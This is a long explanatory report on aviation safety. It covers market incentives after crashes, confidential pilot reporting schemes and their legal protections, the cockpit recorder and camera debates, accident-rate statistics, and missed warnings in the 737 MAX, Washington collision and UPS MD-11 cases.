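Passengers seem to forget quickly. Borenstein and Zimmerman found virtually no effect on demand before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes. In 13 later accidents, airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months. Even that result was barely statistically significant, and it is puzzling because Rose calculates that it implies more than $100 million in lost revenue per crash, far more than the fall in the airlines' share value. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, estimate that an average-sized airline lost about $40 million in revenue and $4.5 million in share value. The gap remains even with these lower figures.

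The evidence on manufacturers depends heavily on one crash. On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed at Chicago, killing 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which had built it, lost about 10% of its market value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Chalk concluded from the 19 accidents he studied that market forces reward safe design, beyond what regulators and courts do. Rose was not convinced, because his data showed no significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed, and investors in 1979 may have been reacting to what the FAA did or might do. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market, even though early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system.

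Her caution seems justified, because a grounding order is a regulator's penalty, even if shareholders are the ones who pay it.

After the grounding that followed the 1979 crash, American's shares fell 5.3% and those of other airlines with DC-10s fell 2.9%, according to a 1989 study by Karels that Rose describes. Airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. This suggests that airlines with the same aircraft share an interest in hearing about its faults. It doesn't support the idea that one airline's crash damages trust in all the others, though a single event can't rule that out.

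Airlines may still believe that they share a reputation. The economist Savage observes that they rarely compete openly on safety, which would make sense if they feared that talk of a competitor's crashes would frighten their own passengers. Share prices may also be a poor measure of what managers care about. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large price movements after accidents but attributed them to investors who treat airline shares as short-term bets. They concluded that these movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

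### The DC-10 cargo door

Seven years before the Chicago crash, the FAA relied on McDonnell Douglas to correct a different fault in the DC-10 instead of issuing a binding order. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables beneath it. The crew managed to land, and nobody died. A baggage handler could force the door's handle shut when the latches had not fully closed. The NTSB recommended a lock that made this impossible, and vents to protect the floor if a door opened anyway.

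FAA staff prepared an airworthiness directive. But the agency's head, John Shaffer, and the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, Jackson McGowen, agreed informally that the company would deal with the problem through its own service bulletins. Airlines did not have the same legal duty to follow bulletins as they did directives.

Later that month Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, warned his managers in a memo that cargo doors would come open again and that he expected this to destroy an aircraft. Convair was the subcontractor that had done the door's detailed design. Its managers did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas, partly because they feared that Convair would have to pay for the changes. As in the game, Convair would have borne the cost of speaking up while others got most of the benefit.

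On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened soon after the aircraft left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control and all 346 people on board died. The FAA then made changes to the door compulsory.

A directive in 1972 might not have prevented the crash. The Turkish aircraft was still at the factory that summer, and workers recorded a modification to the lock that they had not done properly. They might have made the same false entry under a legal order. But with a directive, every airline and foreign regulator would at least have known that the FAA considered the door unsafe, and someone might have checked.

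### The case for relying on the market

Some economists think firms already have good reasons to be safe. A crash can lead to lawsuits, raise insurance premiums and frighten customers. Passengers cannot judge the design of a cargo door, but Rose points out that the airlines that buy the aircraft are knowledgeable customers.

The record after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, gives this view some support. The accident rate was 54% lower in the following decade than in the decade before, although critics had expected airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell even faster in the first years. These figures show that price competition did little visible harm, but they don't show that the FAA's safety rules were unnecessary, because airlines still had to obey them.

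Evidence from small commuter airlines supports both regulation and the view that firms can improve safety on their own. The FAA tightened its safety rules for these airlines in 1978, and their rate of passenger deaths was less than half as high in 1979–85 as in 1970–78. But the commuter airlines in Allegheny's network matched the safety record of the jet airlines over 1970–80, while commuter airlines as a whole did much worse. Allegheny insisted on higher standards than the law did, perhaps because it was a large airline with a reputation to protect.

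Reputation probably does less to motivate firms that are short of money, because an airline that may not survive the year has less reason to spend money protecting its good name. In a study of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986, Rose found that a rise in operating margin from 5% to 10% was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year, and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link appeared to be strongest among small and medium-sized airlines.

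Market incentives give a firm much more reason to prevent crashes by fixing its own aircraft than to tell competitors about a fault. A manufacturer that quietly corrects a fault has protected its reputation, and a letter warning its rivals could become evidence in a lawsuit. An insurer that covers several airlines does gain if a lesson from one reaches the rest. But the higher premiums that Mitchell and Maloney measured came after crashes, and an insurer can't charge more for a fault that nobody has told it about.

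## What protects those who report, and what does the protection cost?

A pilot who makes a mistake has much the same reason to keep quiet as a manufacturer that finds a fault. Suppose a captain climbs 600 feet above the altitude a controller assigned, notices, and descends before any other aircraft comes near. If the instructions were confusing, other crews could easily make the same mistake, but a captain who reports it admits breaking a federal rule. Authorities and airlines deal with this by promising not to use certain reports and recordings against the people involved, though each promise binds only some of those who might want to use them.

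### Reporting to NASA

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding the controller's clearance. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the American Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces confidential reporting in the United States to the lack of information sharing that this crash exposed.

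The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and agreed that August to let NASA run it. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, a power NASA did not have. The FAA expected more reports if NASA kept the reporters anonymous, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA calls its part the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

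The captain fills in a form with a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and promptly alerts the FAA and others.

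With an ordinary report, NASA can contact the captain to ask questions. It then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, along with company names (NASA, 2021). Because NASA no longer has the captain's name, it can't reveal it, but it also can't ask the captain another question if a similar report arrives a year later.

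NASA puts the stripped reports in a database that anyone can search, and describes some of them in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

### What the captain gets in return

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the captain's report to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn about the climb from radar, without seeing the report. It can then investigate and find that the captain broke the rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if:

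- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the captain in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the captain can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have become aware of it.

The returned strip is the captain's proof of having filed a report. The FAA can still record the violation, so a captain who benefits from the waiver once may not get another for five years. The waiver is also less secure than the ban on using reports, because it is an FAA policy set out in a circular, which does not have the force of law.

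Only the person named on the report's identification strip qualifies for the waiver. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) describes captains who wrote that they were also reporting on behalf of their first officers, which did not qualify the first officers for the waiver. NASA prefers separate reports anyway, since two accounts of an incident usually contain more information than one.

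### Company schemes

Many American airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The members try to agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it. If they accept it, the FAA takes no enforcement action and the airline normally doesn't discipline the employee. The committee can ask for extra training, and an employee who refuses may lose the protection. The committee doesn't accept reports involving crimes, the use of drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

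ASAP suits problems that the airline can fix itself. If the captain misread a badly designed checklist, the committee can ask for a new one, whereas NASA can only pass the report on. But the captain has to trust an employer and a regulator who both sit on the committee. Each scheme also depends on an agreement that the parties must renew. The agreement covering American Airlines pilots lapsed in 2008, after the airline and the union could not agree on how far it should protect pilots from discipline.

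### Recordings and pooled data

The FAA originally promised not to use cockpit audio in enforcement, according to testimony at an NTSB hearing (2004). Its regulations still prevent it from using the recordings to impose fines or take action against a licence. The NTSB's practice was to publish relevant parts of the transcript but never the audio, and Congress made this law in 1982. Without that law, the Freedom of Information Act might have forced the NTSB to release the audio. A 2000 law gave cockpit video the same protection, the NTSB notes, although no airliner had to carry a camera. A judge can let the parties to a lawsuit hear the audio if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, but they must keep it confidential.

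Two other regulations cover the data that airlines collect on ordinary flights. In 14 CFR 13.401, the FAA promises not to punish airlines or their employees over data from approved monitoring programmes, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Under 14 CFR Part 193, the FAA must withhold safety information that companies or individuals have volunteered, though it can release some to correct a dangerous condition or help a criminal investigation.

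Part 193 protects only volunteered information, so an operator could lose that protection if the FAA made monitoring compulsory. In the FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), an advisory panel of industry, union and FAA representatives asked the agency to close this gap.

European law combines compulsory reporting with "just culture", aviation's term for not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing gross negligence and wilful violations. Regulation 376/2014 forbids employers to penalise staff on the basis of these compulsory reports. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law requires them to. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

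| Protection | Who benefits | Against whom | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | The person who reports | The FAA | Crimes, accidents and, for the waiver, deliberate violations |
| ASAP | The employee who reports | The FAA and the employer | Crimes, drugs or alcohol, falsification, intentional disregard for safety |
| Ban on using cockpit audio for penalties | Pilots and the airline | The FAA | Does not bind the airline or foreign authorities |
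| Ban on publishing cockpit audio | Pilots and their families | The NTSB | Relevant parts of the transcript become public |
| 14 CFR 13.401 | The airline and its employees | The FAA | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| 14 CFR Part 193 | Whoever supplied the information | Disclosure by the FAA | Urgent safety needs, criminal investigations |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Reporters and others named in reports | Employers and governments | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, national criminal law |

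### Why voluntary reports are poor statistics

Suppose American pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 10% of the cases, then stray 800 times the next year and report 25%. NASA would receive 100 reports the first year and 200 the second, even though flying had become safer. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many mistakes went unreported.

The waiver probably distorts the numbers further. AOPA says pilots often file reports to qualify for it. A pilot has more reason to do this after a mistake that radar would show than after a moment of confusion that nobody else noticed. The database may therefore over-represent mistakes visible on radar.

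NASA can still learn something useful without an accurate count. One clear account of a misleading chart may be enough to get it corrected. Airlines can measure how often aircraft stray from their assigned altitude by using recorder data, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report a mistake.

### What stays hidden

Secrecy can also keep facts from people with a good claim to them. A passenger can't look up which airlines have the most unstable approaches. Someone whose husband died in a crash may want to know whether the airline's pilots had warned about the same hazard, but any warnings may be in confidential reports.

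Defenders of protection usually argue that without a promise of it, there would be no reports to disclose. This argument is strong when people volunteer the information, but weaker for cockpit audio, which airlines must record whether or not pilots agree. Protection also normally covers only the report, not the event, so lawyers can still use wreckage, maintenance records and witnesses.

American courts have disagreed about whether to protect ASAP reports in lawsuits. After an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal judge in Florida gave the airline's reports limited protection from the victims' lawyers. After the Comair crash at Lexington in 2006, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to do the same. A pilot who files a report therefore can't be sure it will stay out of a lawsuit.

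The FAA's advisory panel asked for a change in the law so that the NTSB would publish only summaries of cockpit conversations and witness interviews, instead of transcripts. That would spare pilots some embarrassment, but it would make it much harder for outsiders to check whether investigators had correctly interpreted what was said.

### Prosecutors and leaks

Confidentiality rules do not keep accidents out of criminal court, as the French convictions over Air France 447 showed. Under both Annex 13 and European law, the authorities can release a cockpit recording for purposes other than the safety investigation if they decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. In 2015 a Scottish judge let prosecutors have the recordings from a 2013 helicopter crash off Shetland that killed four passengers, although pilots had objected that this would discourage openness.

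Few people would want a rule that protected even a pilot who had crashed on purpose. But a pilot deciding whether to report an honest mistake has to guess whether a prosecutor will later call it "gross negligence", which is much easier to identify in extreme cases than in ordinary ones. Removing the reporter's name, as NASA does, protects reporters better than a legal test applied afterwards.

Recordings also leak. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, somebody leaked the audio from the Cali crash to the media, and *Dateline NBC* broadcast it. The families heard the pilots' last moments on television. The FAA's panel also lists leaked audio from the GOL 1907 crash in Brazil and the Germanwings 9525 crash in France.

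In 2026 the NTSB found that its public files on the November 2025 crash of a UPS cargo aircraft at Louisville, Kentucky, revealed more than it intended. The files included a spectrogram, a picture of how the frequencies in a sound change over time, and somebody used artificial intelligence to turn it back into cockpit audio. NDTV's *flydubai Scare Renews Debate Over Cockpit Video Recorders* reports that the NTSB temporarily closed public access to its investigation files to remove the material. The agency had followed its rule against releasing audio, but the rule was written when few people would have thought of a picture as a recording.

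Airlines kept recording after these leaks because the law requires it. A leak from ASRS could do more damage, since pilots could stop sending reports.

### Twenty-five hours of conversation

When the FAA proposed 25-hour voice recorders, 37 commenters raised concerns about privacy. A 25-hour recording may contain several earlier flights, including remarks by pilots who had nothing to do with the accident, while a two-hour recording contains little except the end of the flight under investigation. Commenters feared that employers would use these remarks to discipline pilots, or that foreign prosecutors would use them in criminal cases. The Teamsters union and several individuals also thought that pilots would talk less freely, which could be dangerous because pilots catch one another's mistakes by speaking up.

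The FAA answered that its rules already prevent it from using recordings to impose penalties, and that Part 193 covers recordings supplied voluntarily. It said that the length of a recording would not change how it handled the contents, and that it knew of no report that it had ever misused or leaked a recording. It concluded that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy risk from recordings it held.

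This is a fair answer to anyone who fears the FAA, but many commenters were worried about what others might do. The FAA told them to raise concerns about recordings it doesn't hold with the airlines that own the recorders. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, wants a law to stop airlines from disclosing the recordings. The travel blog One Mile at a Time found this strange and asked why an airline would want to publish them. An airline probably wouldn't, but it could use a recording to discipline a pilot without publishing it.

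The FAA is right that its promise applies equally to 25-hour and two-hour recordings, but the longer recording exposes over 12 times as much conversation, which matters to a pilot who doesn't trust the airline. A law that let airlines use the audio only for safety would address most of this objection without shortening the recording.

### Cameras in the cockpit

Pilots' unions have fought even harder against cameras. The NTSB began asking for them in April 2000, after EgyptAir flight 990 dived into the Atlantic in October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The recorders showed that the autopilot had disconnected and that both engines' fuel switches had moved to "cutoff". They also recorded the first officer repeating an Arabic phrase that means "I rely on God". The NTSB attributed the dive to his control inputs. Egypt's aviation authority accused the Americans of using "selected facts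 and speculative conclusions", according to The Air Current. Video might have settled who moved the flight controls and fuel switches.

The crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, raised a similar question. According to the preliminary report, both fuel switches moved to "cutoff", one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. The flight data recorder stores a switch's position but not who moved it. Aviation Week's opinion article *It Is Time For Cameras In The Cockpit* argues that people speculate when investigators can't establish the cause.

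ALPA has argued that video adds almost nothing to the existing recorders and could mislead investigators. The FAA's panel gives the example of a camera that shows a foot on a rudder pedal, but not whether the foot is pushing the pedal or the pedal is moving by itself. This is a good reason not to rely on video alone, but newer flight data recorders store the force on the pedals, so investigators could compare that force with the video.

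The UK Civil Aviation Authority found that cockpit cameras had some benefits but were less effective than some investigators had claimed (Rosenkrans, 2007). It advised against showing pilots' faces. In a test that began in 2005, the US FAA and NTSB put cameras in a small aircraft and extracted more than 50 measurements equivalent to those on a flight data recorder. The FAA said the test also revealed weaknesses that would need fixing before it could require cameras.

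The privacy objection is harder to answer. The International Federation of Airworthiness quotes an unnamed pilot who did not want his family and "a million strangers" to watch him die. American law forbids the NTSB to release such a video, but it did not keep the Cali audio off television. Airliners also fly to countries where American law does not apply. Keeping faces out of the video would reduce the harm from a leak, but families might still recognise a voice or a pair of hands.

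Regulators have spent much of the past 25 years waiting for one another to require cameras. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) recommended them in March 2003, after the Swissair 111 crash, and the country's regulator, Transport Canada, promised to require them. By 2005 Transport Canada would act only if other countries agreed on common rules, and in 2013 it said it would take no further action. In the United States, the NTSB had sent the FAA 14 recommendations on cameras by April 2014 and judged its replies to all but one unacceptable, according to the TSB's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026).

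The NTSB asked again for cockpit cameras after Air France 447 and the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370. AVweb's *NTSB Recommends Cockpit Cameras on Airlines* reported that ALPA, the pilots' union, called this a "premature overreaction". A June 2023 House bill would have required video recorders on airliners, according to AIN (2024), but the law Congress passed in May 2024 did not require them.

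The FAA's panel opposed requiring cameras on airliners in August 2025. This was not very surprising, since one of its three chairs came from ALPA and another from the airlines' trade association, while the NTSB was only an observer. The panel cited the leaks and the lack of legal protection abroad. It also noted that each cockpit might need five or six cameras, and that the price was unknown because nobody was making a recorder certified to the FAA's standard.

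As an alternative, the panel suggested recording what the cockpit screens display and which switches the crew operate. This would protect the pilots' privacy and help investigators with many accidents. It would not have shown who moved the fuel switches on the Air India flight.

The same panel supported cameras in charter helicopters, where a leaked video would be just as painful for a pilot's family. One difference is that many small helicopters carry no crash recorders, so a camera adds more information. The panel apparently thought a large enough benefit could outweigh privacy concerns.

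In March 2026 the Canadian investigators closed their recommendation after 23 years. They still thought cameras would substantially help investigations, but saw little prospect of international agreement. They rated the remaining risk as low because investigators have other recordings. No major aviation authority required cameras on large airliners.

The argument started again in autumn 2026, when a flydubai pilot stabbed his colleague during a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv. The Boeing 737 fell more than 14,000 feet in less than 30 seconds before passengers and crew broke into the cockpit and stopped him, according to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The FAA said it was still reviewing the advice its panel had given it more than a year earlier.

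## How much safer has this made flying, and when were warnings missed?

Pilots give up some privacy, and firms some secrecy, because recording and reporting are supposed to prevent crashes. Crashes have become much rarer. The Flight Safety Foundation cites these figures from a study in the *Journal of Air Transport Management* for a passenger's risk of dying on any one flight worldwide, whether from an accident or a deliberate act.

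| Period | Risk of dying per flight | Fall from the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 42% |

*Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of flying has roughly halved every ten years and is now about a fortieth of what it was in 1968–77.

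Bad years still happen by chance. Airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year, so a 1 in 13.7 million risk of death implies an average of about 365 deaths a year. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026) calls 2025 a deadly year for aviation. The Air India crash and the Washington collision killed 305 people on board the two airliners. Smaller crashes added to that, but the total was probably not far from the average.

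Daleo's *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* gives the latest official American figures. Civil aircraft had 1,201 accidents in 2024, or about 4.5 per 100,000 flight hours, down from 6.6 in 2010. Deaths fell from 477 to 321. Most of these accidents involved private aircraft, so the figures are a poor guide to airline safety. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009, when a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, and January 2025. Runway incursions fell from 33 per million take-offs and landings in 2023 to 26 so far in 2026.

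### The claim of an 83% fall

In August 1996, a month after TWA 800 exploded, the White House set up a commission on aviation safety under Vice President Al Gore. The following February, the commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, according to *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, adopted that target.

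CAST chooses its remedies by estimating how much of the total risk each kind of past accident accounts for, then weighing the possible remedies by cost and expected benefit. As a simplified example, suppose a better warning would have had a 90% chance of preventing a crash that killed everyone on board, and half the fleet has it. The warning then removes 45% of the risk that crash represents. CAST also promotes its remedies abroad, according to slides published by ICAO.

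The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 American airline accidents that killed someone or destroyed the aircraft. Together they add up to only 13.9 planeloads, because most people on board survived.

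CAST reported that the fatality risk fell 83% from 1998 to 2008. This doesn't show that the government met its goal, which GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, defined as 80% fewer fatal accidents per million flight hours. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose one decade has ten fatal accidents that kill everyone on board, and the next has five that each kill a third of the people on board, with the same amount of flying. Fatality risk falls by 83%, but the fatal accident rate falls by only half.

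Fatality risk is a reasonable measure because it reflects passengers' chances of survival, but it varies a lot from year to year when crashes are rare. CAST's next goal was to halve this risk between 2010 and 2025. The average for 2000–2022 was 0.6 planeloads a year. In 2025, the Washington collision killed everyone on the airliner and a UPS crash killed the whole crew of a cargo aircraft. If CAST counts both in the usual way, they add up to two planeloads.

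### How much credit do recording and sharing deserve?

American officials give CAST only part of the credit for the 83% fall. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes it to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, uses the same qualification. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, credits only the team's remedies.

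Some of the 83% fall would probably have happened without CAST. The worldwide risk had been halving every decade since the 1970s, before CAST existed. If the American risk had done the same, that would account for 50 of the 83 percentage points, leaving 33 to explain. This is a rough estimate, because the American trend may not have matched the world's. The White House also set its target after a run of crashes, and a rate measured from an unusually bad period tends to fall even if the underlying risk stays the same.

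Pooled airline data can explain almost none of the 83%, because CAST did not adopt its first remedies based on ASIAS, the American data pool, until 2009. The pool has contributed modestly since then. A 2013 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, found that confidential ASIAS data had led to 5 of the 76 remedies CAST had identified since 2007. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* later put the number at 19.

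Crash recorders have a better claim to have made flying safer, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of new technology. Pilots used to fly sound aircraft into mountains fairly often. Newer warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, so they can alert the crew much earlier than the old ones. By 2009 no aircraft with a working system of this kind had crashed in that way, according to AeroSafety World (2009), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. Engineers deserve credit for inventing the new system, but the recorders from the 1995 Cali crash showed that the old warning had come too late. That evidence helped the NTSB argue for the new system, which the FAA then made compulsory.

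Better aircraft can't be the whole explanation either. Airlines in some poorer countries fly the same Boeings and Airbuses with a much worse record. The difference could come from training, airports or government oversight as easily as from the use of data. Nobody has run an experiment in which similar airlines flew with and without recorders, so any percentage assigned to recording would be a guess. Investigations based on recordings probably account for much of the long-run improvement, and pooling data for a small part so far.

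### What the auditors found at ASIAS

The 2013 audit found that ASIAS had grown from 11 airlines to 44, which operated 95% of American airline flights, but only 24 of them supplied flight data, covering about 41% of airline flights. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it did not have enough maintenance staff to download the rest. Some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year were missing altogether. ASIAS also held far fewer reports from mechanics, dispatchers and cabin crew than from pilots.

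The auditors were more critical of the limits on who could use the results. FAA inspectors could not see trends from the airlines' confidential data, even with the names removed. Of the inspectors and analysts surveyed, 37% had never heard of ASIAS. Of those who had, 74% said that national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. The FAA had promised to provide trends by the end of 2010, then moved the date to December 2015.

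The FAA argued that airlines had not supplied the data for use in surveillance. That is a good reason to keep an inspector from reading one airline's files, since airlines might stop sharing data if it helped the FAA punish them. But it is a weak reason to withhold national trends, because an inspector who learned that one aircraft type was having more unstable approaches nationwide could look for the problem at a local airline without knowing which competitors had reported it.

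In a March 2021 follow-up, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) reported that ASIAS now had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said made 99% of airline flights, but that inspectors still lacked access to national trends. The FAA also had no robust way to prioritize requests for analysis. It had planned to finish the tools for predicting accidents by 2018, but now expected to integrate them fully in 2025. The FAA accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations and, according to HSToday, planned to carry them out by June 2022.

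### Boeing 737 MAX

A warning can be lost in four ways: no one collects the information, whoever has it does not disclose it, the people who receive it misinterpret it or do not analyse it, or they understand the danger and do not act.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, an almost new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days later. The data showed that the two angle-of-attack sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees, and that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed its own nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

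Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) caused these movements. It adjusted the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on only one of the two sensors, and that sensor was wrong on this flight.

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. The voice recorder was not recovered from the seabed until January. In the directive, the FAA told pilots to use an existing procedure, which included switching off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, but did not mention the MCAS software. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later, and many pilots learned only then that it existed.

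In early December the FAA used its standard risk method for airliner faults to estimate that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing left the software as it was. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, because it expected the directive to control the risk in the meantime.

The FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes over about 45 years was alarming, but probably too low. It works out to one crash every three years, or roughly a 10% chance of one in any four months. The FAA had based the estimate on a planned fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than a tenth of those were flying, so the chance at that point should have been much smaller. The second crash came four months after the directive. This could have been very bad luck, but the FAA had assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly, which now looks optimistic.

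Boeing had withheld information relevant to that assumption. It had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. During development, it had also made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about this change. A jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Boeing had also discovered in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

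Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. The pilots switched off the electric motor, as the directive required, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel to bring the tail surface back. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and others had grounded it.

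Before the first crash, the main failure was not disclosing information. Within days of the crash, investigators knew from the recorder what the aircraft had been doing, and the FAA had its own estimate within about five weeks. By then the problem was mostly a failure to act on what was known, though a less optimistic analysis would have made it harder to leave the aircraft in service.

### The collision near Washington

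In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, in some of the most closely watched airspace in the world. In March 2025, the NTSB reported that it had found 15,214 cases in existing data where helicopters and airliners near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. These occurred between October 2021 and December 2024, at a rate of about 13 a day. In 85 cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

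The larger number is less damning than it looks, because helicopters had an approved route along the river beneath the approaches, and pilots could legally pass fairly close if they had each other in sight. But the 85 closest encounters, about two a month, should have made someone check how much room the route left. A helicopter at the highest permitted altitude might have had only 75 feet of vertical clearance from an aircraft landing on Runway 33, according to Aviation International News' *Task Group* (2026). An altimeter can be wrong by that much and still pass the crew's check on the ground.

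In its final findings, the NTSB put much of the blame on the FAA. As KEYT reported, the probable cause included the position of the helicopter route and the agency's "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data". It also included the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision, and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. In testimony about the report, NTSB (2026) listed a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the weaknesses at both the FAA and the Army. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said "We should be angry, because for years, no one listened", Skores and Muntean reported for CNN.

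The final safeguard, onboard collision warning, was also weak. Walsh explains in *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* that the airliner's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, but did not issue instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground. The helicopter had no integrated traffic-warning system.

This was mainly a failure to analyze, and then a failure to act. The airlines' data pool, ASIAS, did not make up for these failures. In 2013, the inspector general had already pointed out that ASIAS had little data from operators other than airlines, although they all share the same airspace. The auditors gave the example of New York, where airliners cross the paths of business jets and helicopters.

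Some of the risk remains. The FAA has abolished the route the Army helicopter was using and permanently restricted helicopters near the airport. But a National Academies committee, which Congress had asked to review the airspace, described several unresolved problems in November 2026:

- Over four days that month, the airport's controllers assigned helicopters no altitudes at all, although the route chart told pilots to expect them. The committee had found the same fault in recordings from the night of the collision.
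- Controllers were not checking the helicopter altitudes on their displays against what the pilots were actually flying.
- After the accident the FAA put the word "should" before every altitude on the chart, which makes the altitudes optional. Its agreement with the Army, dated 2007, treats them as compulsory.
- No standard governed how wide a helicopter route was.

A written rule would settle the third and fourth of these, but the first two depend on what controllers do every day. One committee member, a former controller, watched the helicopter position on four occasions. He said that on the most recent one, controllers failed to give proper clearances half the time.

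### UPS flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft tore away from the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

The engine of an MD-11 hangs from a structure called a pylon. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches the pylon to the wing. The NTSB's January 2026 *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reported that the bearing's outer ring had cracked all the way round from a groove on its inner surface and split in two. Both lugs had also broken.

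Boeing, which bought the MD-11's designer in 1997, had known about such cracks for years. In February 2011 it wrote to operators about four earlier failures of the ring on three aircraft. Boeing recommended a newer bearing without the groove when a bearing needed replacing, but still allowed operators to fit the old kind. It also told them that a failed bearing would not endanger the aircraft.

More importantly, neither the 2011 letter nor an earlier one from 2008 mentioned damage to the lugs, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). In 2002, an operator had found a broken ring and a bent lug. In September 2007, mechanics found another broken ring, this time with a crack in the lug. Boeing concluded that the crack would hardly grow, and that if one lug failed the other would hold. It told the FAA that the problem was "not a safety issue". UPS read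 both letters and decided to do nothing.

NTSB investigators eventually found ten earlier failures. Boeing alone knew of five, the FAA alone knew of two, and both knew of another two. Neither knew of the most recent, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022. Nobody outside the investigation had seen all ten together. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case, so its staff could not explain at the NTSB's hearing in May 2026 why the company had classed only some of the failures as reportable.

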